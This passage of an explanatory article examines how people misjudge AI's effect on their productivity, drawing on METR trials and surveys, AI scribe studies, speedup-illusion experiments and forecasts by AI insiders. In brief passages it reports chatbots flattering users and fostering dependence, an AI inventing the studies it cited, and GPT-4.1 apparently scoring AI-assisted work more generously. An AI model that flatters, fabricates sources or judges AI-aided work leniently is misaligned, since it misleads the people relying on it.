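Agents also made task times harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the benefit of AI had grown, and began to redesign the study.

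### Faster at what?

Even an accurate estimate of a speedup can exaggerate how much AI helps, because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five, so she produces four documents and, on average, 0.8 of a code change per day. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and she produces four documents and four code changes. There are at least three ways to measure her productivity gain.

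| Measure | Before or without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do her old day's work | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.67x |
| Value of a day's work | 1.79 | 4 | 2.24x |
| Time to do her new day's work | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3x |

The value figures assume that a day's work is worth the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so extra code is worth less without documents to go with it. The value gain is larger than the gain on her old work because she can now do more of the work that AI has made quick. But it is smaller than the gain on her new work, which includes code changes that weren't worth five hours each to her before. If someone asks how much faster AI makes her and she thinks about today's work, she will truthfully answer "three times".

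METR calls the worst cases "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon having an agent build a beautiful dashboard that would have taken two weeks by hand, when a rough chart would have done. The speedup is large, but the dashboard is worth little more than the chart. The order in the table also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each job and dividing their time sensibly. METR warns that the order could reverse if they are wrong about how much AI helps.

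### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents should have given matching answers to two of the questions but didn't, which suggests that people find such comparisons difficult even when speed isn't involved.

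Respondents also estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work a year earlier. Their median answer for March 2025 was 1.3x. This is close to what developers in the first trial believed at about that time, when they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast. The trial found that AI actually slowed those developers down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may have been right about themselves, but the similar estimates aren't independent evidence that either group was correct.

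Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. People who had thought a lot about AI or held unusual views of it may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. Heavier users and people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but this alone doesn't show that using AI inflates people's estimates.

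METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, and METR offers four possible reasons. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or they may have overcorrected. Their work might also differ from other people's, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first reason. Another possible reason is that they have something to lose by reporting large speedups, because their employer is known for finding that people overestimate them.

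A smaller study also found modest estimates among METR's staff. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven employees had done with the coding agent Claude Code in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. By its estimates, the employees worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks. Several of them also estimated their own speedups, and every answer was below the figure based on the model's estimates. The employees may still have been right, because the model usually gave longer times than people did when METR compared the two on 34 samples of work. METR also treats its figures as rough upper limits because they leave out work done without AI. For example, someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

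In the larger survey, METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It inspected finished work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. We can't infer from seven extreme answers how inaccurate ordinary answers are, but some people do sincerely report larger gains than a reviewer can find in their work.

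### Surveys inside AI companies

AI companies ask their own staff similar questions and publish some of the answers in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These surveys are small. According to METR, those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview polled 130 people on Slack. METR suspects that respondents compare how long their current tasks take with and without AI, which would exaggerate the gain for the same reason as in the engineer's "three times" estimate.

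Kwa (2026) compares Anthropic employees' estimates of their output with what they produced. In a March 2026 survey, the median employee reported a fourfold increase in output. In the second quarter, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, then under a standard economic formula research output increased by the square root of eight, or 2.8x. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5x because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and because researchers may produce code of little use, sometimes just for fun. Others at METR disagree with this analysis, and help with tasks other than coding would raise the figure. Still, the analysis suggests that employees overestimated the increase by less than a sceptic might expect from the survey numbers alone.

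Anthropic's public assessment was lower still. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview put AI's effect on the overall pace of the company's progress "well short" of a doubling. This doesn't necessarily contradict the staff, because progress also depends on computing power. But under one formula that Kwa cites, the pace of progress doubles when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. The fourfold gain that employees reported would slightly more than double it, so on that formula the company must have thought the real gain was smaller.

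### Doctors and their AI scribes

Since METR's first trial, researchers have also compared perceived time savings with recorded time among doctors who use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) studied physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, whose records system logged how long they spent on notes. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced that time. Among all 310 users, average logged time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. The physicians were therefore right on average that they were spending less time on notes, but without a comparison group, the study could not establish that the scribe was the cause.

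But the physicians' answers were almost useless for telling who had saved time. A physician whose time on notes hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying the scribe had cut it "significantly". For a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a huge reduction, the chance was 43%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that asked its physicians which of them could now see more patients would therefore pick many of the wrong ones.

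*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in Hawaii reported larger time savings from an AI scribe than the logs recorded. Of 79 clinicians surveyed, 25 reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours before they started using the scribe, and 6 did afterwards. In the logs, the 45 heaviest users spent 13.6 minutes less per day on notes, but their time on records outside working hours fell by less than four minutes a day, a change that could have been due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the logs covered only those 45 clinicians. Clinicians also rated note-writing as 46% less mentally demanding than before, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that this relief may be a real benefit even though the scribe saves less time than clinicians think.

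### Wishful thinking or a hard sum?

The economists in METR's first trial had no obvious reason to hope that AI would speed up other people's programming, yet they overestimated its effect as much as the machine-learning specialists did. Earlier experiments with simpler tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, so the economists' forecast of 39% was reasonable given the published evidence. The developers may have started with the same honest mistake, but it is harder to explain why, after months of work, they still believed AI had sped them up.

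The developers had recorded how long their tasks took, and screen recordings confirmed that their records weren't biased enough to explain the slowdown. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they never found out how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. They could only compare it with different tasks, and each developer did only eight or nine tasks with AI, on average, and seven without. The researchers themselves needed 246 tasks and a statistical adjustment to detect the slowdown.

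Lobentanzer connects such errors with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. That can't be the whole explanation, because someone who expects every job to take 20% less time than it will, with or without AI, still gets the ratio between the times with and without AI right. To overestimate the benefit of AI, people must be more optimistic about the jobs they do with it than about the jobs they do without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found this pattern when members of the public predicted how long simple tasks would take.

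In both trials, people guessed that AI gave them a moderate boost, although it slowed METR's developers by a fifth and more than doubled the Copilot users' speed. Simply wanting AI to work doesn't explain why the Copilot users underestimated it. Using AI also barely changed people's estimates. METR's developers lowered their estimate of the speedup from 24% to 20%, and Copilot users gave the same estimate as people who had only watched a demonstration. This looks more like a conventional guess that experience fails to correct than like hope, but two trials with very different tasks and outdated tools are weak evidence for a general rule.

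People may also mistake ease for speed. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and the San Francisco researchers suggest that a lighter mental load could feel like saved time. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a case study of one company, found that the hours employees said AI had saved them were only weakly correlated (0.11) with their ratings of how it affected their mental load. One employee wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". People can also like a tool without claiming that it saves them a lot of time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

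None of these studies varied how much people wanted AI to help, so none can rule out wishful thinking. The low estimates from METR's staff hint that overestimating the speedup is an honest mistake that information can reduce. But that holds only if the first of METR's four explanations is right, and nobody has timed the staff to check.

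## Does using AI itself make people more optimistic about it?

Before METR's trial began, the developers taking part already overestimated how much AI would speed them up, so their mistake can't show how using AI affects people's opinion of it. Other researchers have compared heavier users with lighter ones, or questioned people before and after they worked with AI.

### Who uses AI and who likes it

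Surveys often find that people who use AI more also think better of it. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 computing students at 23 Dutch schools, colleges and universities. Among those in higher education, heavier users worried less about AI's effect on their learning and had more confidence in its guidance. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent users were less likely to believe AI undermines independent thinking.

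As in the example of the 100 programmers, a single survey can't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind about it. A student may use AI very little because he already fears it will stop him learning to program.

Users and non-users also differ in other ways. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues describe an earlier study of an introductory programming course, which found that students with better grades, more confidence or less fear of failure used AI less often and later in their work. Comparing heavy and light users in that course would therefore have partly meant comparing weaker and stronger students.

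Opinions about AI can also affect what people notice when they use it. Cun and colleagues asked participants to rate the reasoning in two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. About nine in ten correctly guessed which text the AI wrote. Readers who preferred the AI's text praised its use of evidence, although the AI had made up the studies it cited. Those who preferred the person's text complained that the AI's lacked evidence. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI influenced their ratings. But participants described those views in the same session as they rated the texts, so reading a good or bad example may have changed the views they reported.

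Americans have not become more hopeful about AI as chatbots have spread, as we would expect if using AI made people hopeful about its effects. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, yet only 16% think AI will benefit society. Americans were also more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The wording of the question matters, because most participants in a survey described in PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI is very bad".

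National trends can't show whether using AI makes individuals more optimistic about it, though. Suppose a third of adults use chatbots, and half of users and a fifth of non-users expect AI to benefit society, or about 30% of all adults. Over the next two years, the share who use chatbots grows to 49%, but bad news about jobs lowers the share of optimists by 15 percentage points in both groups. Only about 20% of adults are now optimistic. The share of optimists is still 30 points higher among users than non-users, and using AI may have caused all of that difference.

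The real figures do suggest that use isn't the main influence on outcome optimism. They reveal nothing about progress optimism.

### Asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56

To find out how using AI affects people's beliefs, researchers have to control who uses it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three experiments by a team based mostly at Stanford, and in the third the researchers decided who used AI. They registered their plans in advance and recruited American adults online. The three experiments had 2,691 participants, counting twice the 307 people who took part in both halves of the second.

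The researchers wrote 24 tasks, half easy and half slightly harder, all of which people could do alone in under five minutes. Participants might have to name the colour that white and black make, add 27 and 56, find a spelling mistake, or write a short thank-you message. When participants used AI, it was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window on the same page.

In the first experiment, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, who read the same tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for only 33%. Almost nobody in that group wanted AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who had to find one used it. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

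The researchers conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. That may be too strong, because stating a preference isn't quite the same as making a prediction, and the people doing the tasks had a chatbot directly below the answer box. Some used it only to check an answer or to see what it would write.

This experiment also gives some evidence that people who like AI choose to use it. Participants who agreed more strongly with statements such as "AI technology is positive for humanity" were more likely to use the chatbot. They answered those questions after the tasks, so using the chatbot could have made them more positive about AI. But help with a thank-you message seems unlikely to have changed many people's views of what AI will do for humanity.

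### Expected and actual savings

The second experiment measured the speedup illusion directly. The researchers asked 600 people to predict how long tasks would take, then timed 1,001 people doing them. A computer assigned each of the people it timed to work alone or to send the chatbot at least one prompt per task. Let *E* be the average time people expected and *T* the average time people took. There is a speedup illusion when

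*E*(alone) − *E*(with AI) > *T*(alone) − *T*(with AI).

The averages were as follows.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving from AI | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |

The predictors were nearly right about how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to type a prompt. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds prompting, longer than the predictors had allowed for the whole task, and another 37.6 seconds reading and using the reply. On the easy tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. It helped most with the longest writing task, a five-sentence product review, where it saved about a minute and a half.

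The illusion was specific to AI. Some predictors imagined getting help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. These predictors expected the help to save about 11 seconds, a fifth of what the other predictors expected AI to save.

People who disliked hard thinking expected AI to save them more time. The researchers infer that these people are more prone to the illusion. The result would also fit wishful thinking, since they presumably want the help more. But they might really be slower on their own, in which case AI would save them more time. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it compared one group's predictions with another group's times without checking whether each person's own prediction was right.

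*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar results. 401 people made predictions and 836 did the tasks. The predictors expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. People working with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted, while predictions about working alone were again accurate on average. The worst case was a logic exercise in which people had to build an argument with the same structure as an example. Predictors thought AI would save more than two minutes, but people took nearly two minutes longer with it than without it because GPT-4o's explanations were so long and hard to follow.

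The same seven researchers ran both projects under the same ethics approval, recruited through the same website and used the same chatbot, so one isn't an independent replication of the other. The sample sizes and some of the tasks differ. For example, people named ten Olympic medallists in one project and five in the other. The researchers don't say in either paper whether anyone took part in both projects, so adding the 1,237 participants to the 2,691 could count some people twice.

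Yu and colleagues also asked participants how often they used AI. Frequent users didn't expect significantly larger savings than other people, and neither did people with a more positive attitude to AI. This doesn't fit well with the idea that use steadily inflates people's expectations of AI, because the most frequent users should then have the highest expectations. Heavy use may inflate some people's expectations and correct other people's, leaving the average unchanged. But a simpler explanation is that most people already believe AI is fast, whether or not they use it.

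### After two tasks with a chatbot

The third experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* is the best evidence that using AI can itself raise people's opinion of it. The researchers randomly divided 592 people into five groups. Two groups had to do two tasks with an AI chatbot, one group getting easy tasks and the other harder ones. Another two groups were split the same way but worked alone. The fifth answered a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two more tasks, both easy, and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

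People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had worked alone. Because people were randomly assigned to use AI or work alone first, differences in character or attitude probably don't explain the gap. People who had worked alone used the chatbot about as often as the group that answered the questionnaire, while people who had used AI used it more. So working with AI made people more likely to choose it, and working alone didn't make them less likely to.

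Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed that the tasks were faster to do without AI. On easy tasks this was generally true, and participants tended to agree. But those who had started by doing two tasks with a chatbot agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, so using it had made their judgement slightly worse. Their beliefs about how much effort AI saved didn't change detectably.

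The researchers warn of a feedback loop in which people overrate AI, use it more, and then overrate it further. Their single-session experiment supports one cycle of this loop, and they acknowledge that participants may have kept using AI out of inertia. One participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." Participants also rated AI's speed after choosing whether to use it again, so some may have been justifying the choice they had just made. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months.

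Adding two numbers is also very different from delegating a day's programming. GPT-4o is old, but a newer model wouldn't have helped much with these tasks, because people spent most of their time writing prompts and reading replies. On a job that takes hours, a minute of typing is a tiny share of the time, so the quality of the model matters a great deal. People may overestimate AI on tiny tasks and underestimate it on larger ones, as the programmers in the 2022 Copilot trial did.

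The experiment didn't test motivated reasoning either. The researchers didn't vary how much participants wanted AI to be fast, and they note that people with more at stake than online survey workers might behave differently. They also didn't ask about future AI.

### Students who overrated AI until they used it

Experience seems to have had the opposite effect on students in a learning experiment. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI. On a test of the subject a week later, taken without AI, that half scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%.

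Contractor and Reyes then asked the students how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 points. Students who had been allowed AI thought it had raised theirs by 3.0 points, which is close to the measured effect. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about eight points, so the students without AI greatly overestimated it.

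The evidence that using AI reduces exaggerated beliefs about it looks strong when students judge themselves, but weaker when they judge other people. Students who had gone without AI estimated that it helped students in general by 14.2 points, while those who had been allowed it estimated 11.2.

| Who was estimating | Gain in own score | Gain in other students' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Students who studied without AI | 25.5 points | 14.2 points |
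| Students allowed to use AI | 3.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Measured effect | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |

Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had helped other people almost four times as much as it had helped them. Access to AI lowered estimates of the personal gain by more than 22 points but estimates of the general gain by only three. If the students had learned that AI makes only a small difference, they should have applied that lesson to their classmates too.

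Motivated reasoning is one possible explanation. Students generally thought they had done badly, guessing on average that they had got about 38% of the questions right when they had actually got 51%. Students who had studied without AI could blame a disappointing score on not having it, while those who had used it might prefer to credit themselves for what they had learned. Both groups would then be protecting their self-image rather than expressing a settled view of AI.

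The experiment's result also has less flattering explanations. Some students who went without AI may have imagined having it during the test, when it would have helped much more. About 30% of the students who were allowed AI didn't use it, and they could correctly answer that it had added nothing to their scores. If they all did so, the other students' estimates of their gains must have averaged about 4.3 points. That is still modest, so the non-users explain only a little of the difference between the groups.

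The students rated their enjoyment of studying at about 5.8 out of 10 when they could use AI and 5.2 when they couldn't, although this difference could be due to chance. They didn't give AI more credit for their scores than it deserved, as would be expected if enjoyment inflated their belief in the tool.

### More helpful but not as fast

A smaller study found that researchers' opinions of AI can improve in some respects while worsening in others. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had student teams write one-page research proposals on language technology and machine learning, then revise them a week later. Only some teams worked with AI. Participants filled in a questionnaire before and after, with answers scored from 1 to 5. These are the averages for people in the AI teams.

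| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up coming up with research ideas | 3.53 | 3.21 |
| Confidence in using AI for research | 3.71 | 3.50 |
| Overall attitude to AI | 4.29 | 4.20 |
| How helpful AI is | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| How much AI improves people's research abilities | 3.22 | 3.43 |
| Trust in AI's suggestions | 2.73 | 2.93 |
| How much human work AI's output needs | 3.60 | 3.21 |

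Participants found that AI saved them less time than they had expected, but that it was more helpful and its output needed less correction. Researchers would have concluded that using AI disappoints people if they had measured only speed, and that it impresses them if they had measured only helpfulness or trust.

The study is too small to show whether either change was real. Only 19 people were on the AI teams, and not all of them answered both questionnaires, so some of the differences may come from who replied. A fall of 0.32 on the speed question equals at most six people choosing an answer one step lower. The confidence answers are even harder to compare, because the middle option was "Neutral" in the first questionnaire and "Moderately" in the second. Chen and colleagues call the results descriptive and don't claim that working with AI caused the changes.

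The published comparison covers only the teams with AI, although the 31 people in teams without AI also took the surveys. If those 31 people's opinions of AI had changed in the same way over the same period, news about AI or the experience of writing a proposal would be a more likely cause than using AI.

The study offers a rough check on whether AI deserved its higher rating for helpfulness. Human reviewers gave the final proposals an average score of 3.52 out of 5 for teams with AI and 3.53 for teams without, so participants who thought AI had helped a lot may have overrated it. But AI may have helped in ways the scores didn't capture. The comparison also isn't a fair one, because the two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20.

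The experiments with students and chatbots seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Doing two quick tasks made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is fast. After half an hour of study and a test, students gave modest estimates of how much AI had helped them but still overestimated how much it helped others. Like METR's developers, people in both cases struggled to judge AI because they never saw how they would have done the same work the other way. Habit, self-regard or existing beliefs about AI could therefore have shaped their answers.

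### What chatbots say about AI

The researchers in Dolan's article suggested that chatbots' optimistic statements about human-level AI could also make the public more optimistic. For that to happen, users would have to ask about the future of AI or come across such statements in answers about something else, and a person who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters may never do either. Users would also have to believe the statements and keep believing them after the chat.

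If users do ask a chatbot about AI's future, its answer may sound too confident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared models' confidence with that of people on questions that have known answers. The models were far more overconfident than people who were about equally accurate, especially where the answers were uncertain. People became less biased as they became less sure, while the models became more biased as uncertainty increased. People gave nearly 35% of their answers a 50:50 chance of being right. The study didn't cover forecasts of AI, but the arrival date of human-level AI is also highly uncertain. Users who take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge could give a chatbot's answer too much weight.

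Even if chatbots did persuade people to expect faster progress, that might make their forecasts more accurate, because Todd found that most groups of forecasters had underestimated it. Chatbots' answers may also vary by model, since training text that ends in 2023 doesn't cover the progress or the worry of the years since.

Chatbots also tend to flatter their users, which might affect views of AI differently. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, found that flattery makes people more dependent on AI. Dependence could give people a reason to hope that the tool is good, though it isn't the same as optimism. And a chatbot that agrees with its user would tell an enthusiast that AGI is close and a sceptic that the industry is a bubble, which would drive their views further apart without making the average user more optimistic.

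Chatbots could inflate belief in AI more directly by judging work that people have done with its help. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the research proposals, it gave an overall score of at least 4 out of 5 to 94% of those from teams with AI and 76% of those from teams without. Human reviewers did so for 28% and 21%. GPT-4.1 scored both groups more generously than the reviewers did, but its average overall score was 0.18 points higher for the AI teams, while the reviewers' average was only 0.04 points higher. The difference between those two gaps could easily be due to chance, and the evidence was only somewhat stronger when Chen and colleagues analyzed all the scores together. Still, a user who asks a chatbot whether AI has improved her work should probably ask a colleague too.

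## Do people who profit from AI expect faster progress than others?

When researchers ask for precise forecasts of AI progress, people in the industry give answers that differ little from those of academics and economists, who mostly have less to gain from optimism. People who build, sell or invest in AI can still gain a lot when others expect it to improve quickly, while people who only use it gain little. Founders raise more money, employees who own shares get richer, and researchers' grant applications look more urgent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims about AI may come "with at least one eye on marketing".

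### An accusation from 2019

In 2019 a critic who had taken part in private discussions of AI risk argued in a long online essay that short "timelines", meaning forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, were a scam. By then, 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years.

The essayist's main argument was about money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that a computer would simulate a human brain within ten years. He went on to lead the Human Brain Project, a European programme with a planned budget of more than a billion euros, but the simulation had not been achieved by 2019. Fear of a rival can also help raise money. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent machines, and American companies formed a research consortium in response. Ten years later, as the project was ending with many of its goals unmet, some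 American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the Japanese threat to get government funding.

The essayist also blamed the way AI researchers treat sceptics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level AI, researchers at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. In 2018, researchers complained that Gary Marcus criticised the dominant approach to AI without offering a solution. If only people with their own plan for AGI may criticise others' plans, the public will mostly hear reasons to think that AGI is coming. One organisation also kept secret its reasons for expecting AGI within 20 years, because it believed that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

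Some readers objected to the word "scam" because it suggests fraud, whereas the essayist thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than lying. Others doubted that the incentives favoured short timelines at all. One pointed out that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. Another listed prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who were then saying AGI was far off. Many researchers feared another "AI winter", when disappointed funders abandon the field, so a professor in 2019 could protect her funding by sounding cautious.

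One reader also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about a bias towards long timelines. The essayist disagreed, but the objection is a good one. Every side has motives, and listing them shows which way people might be biased but not how biased they are. Six years later, another participant who had been sceptical of AI's boosters wrote that the boosters had been right in 2019 to think people underrated AI, "whatever their incentives".

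### How a stake could lead to a fast forecast

An executive might tell investors that AGI will arrive in 2028 while privately expecting it in 2040. The evidence for such a strategic statement would be a gap between the executive's public and private forecasts. Alternatively, a financial stake might change what the executive sincerely believes. The two forecasts would then match, but the private one would have moved to an earlier date after the executive joined the company or received shares.

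Another possibility is that the AI industry attracts people who already expect fast progress, and that having a stake in it changes nobody's mind. Suppose half of 1,000 engineers expect AGI by 2035. If 6% of the believers and 2% of the doubters take jobs at AI companies, the companies get 30 believers and 10 doubters. Three-quarters of their staff then expect AGI by 2035, although no one has changed their forecast. Investors sort themselves in the same way, because people who buy AI shares tend to think the shares are cheap.

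Employees may also expect faster progress because they see unreleased models and internal test results, so a survey that finds a gap between insiders and outsiders doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding no gap is more informative, because stakes, self-selection and impressive inside knowledge should all make insiders forecast faster progress.

### Experts and the public

The widest gaps are in optimism about AI's effects. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers Pew Research Center surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 AI experts. In these surveys, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also more likely to feel more excited than concerned about AI (47% to 11%).

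Profit is only one possible reason for the difference between experts and the public. People who think a technology will do harm rarely spend their careers developing it, and experts also know more about AI.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap in a smaller international survey, in which 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The survey also found that 31% of practitioners, compared with 4% of the public, thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since faster development can mean better pay and promotion for practitioners. But self-interest may influence opinions about what companies should be allowed to do more than it influences forecasts. The survey also relied on 76 practitioners and 212 members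 of the public who chose to respond to emails and online posts.

Experts also tend to expect more progress than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), experts rated most predictions about AI as more likely than the public did, but rated some as much less likely. People who wanted to promote AI, or had talked themselves into believing in it, would have less reason to be so selective.

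### Company staff, academics and professional forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel that allows a closer comparison. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They put the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions.

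Across 68 forecasts whose answers could clearly be ranked by how much AI progress they implied, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% and more in 21%. The typical difference was modest. Excluding ties, a randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

The differences among the four groups of experts were even smaller. Comparing every pair of groups on each of the 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support the popular idea that AI companies' employees expect faster gains than other experts do.

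That conclusion is slightly too strong. Half of the 408 comparisons, such as those between economists and policy specialists, don't involve industry. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of the project. The groups are also small. By a rough calculation, comparing the 76 industry panellists with 68 economists would detect a gap as large as the one between experts and the public on self-driving taxis about 80% of the time, but a gap half that size only about 30% of the time. The panel is therefore good evidence against a large difference between industry and everyone else, but a moderate one could have gone undetected, especially among the 20 people with the most to gain.

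Superforecasters make a useful comparison because their reputation depends on accuracy and most of them don't work in AI. In 2025 they expected less progress than the experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in only 4%. By spring 2026 the difference had reversed on two prominent questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expected that agreement in 2047 and the median expert expected it in 2050. The table shows three other questions.

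| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 (median, asked in 2025) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Year when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (median, asked in 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years (asked in 2026) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

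The experts' stakes presumably didn't shrink in those nine months, so stakes can't easily explain why they went from expecting more progress than the superforecasters to expecting slightly less. The two rounds asked mostly different questions, but both asked about AI's impact on society by 2040. On that question, superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did, which would make sense if the superforecasters had started out knowing less about AI and then caught up. The superforecasters were also more hopeful than the experts about AI's effects, so people can be optimistic about outcomes without having a career in AI. However, some of the panel's experts study AI's dangers for a living, which may lower the experts' figure.

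A second survey came close to testing AI companies' own staff. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 were. AI experts, economists, superforecasters and the public all considered the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the least likely. The four groups' median forecasts for American economic growth up to 2030 were all either 2.4% or 2.5% a year.

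AI experts and economists differed more when Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid AI progress. The median AI expert then predicted economic growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for economists. So the two groups may disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do to the economy. That effect matters to investors as much as when powerful AI arrives, because AI that arrives on time but adds little to growth would disappoint them.

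Unfortunately, the main results combine the 27 "AI experts" from industry with the 25 from policy organisations. Only 3% of the 4,866 invited specialists completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Engineers who think that AGI is two years away may have been less likely to spend that time on it.

### The bosses are different

Company leaders' public forecasts are much faster than the panel's. *Introducing LEAP* compares several of them with the experts' answers. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. The panel's average expert expected only 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid scenario in which, for example, AI outcompetes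 every human software engineer. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but corrected the wording after readers noticed that the question asked about panellists' future votes.

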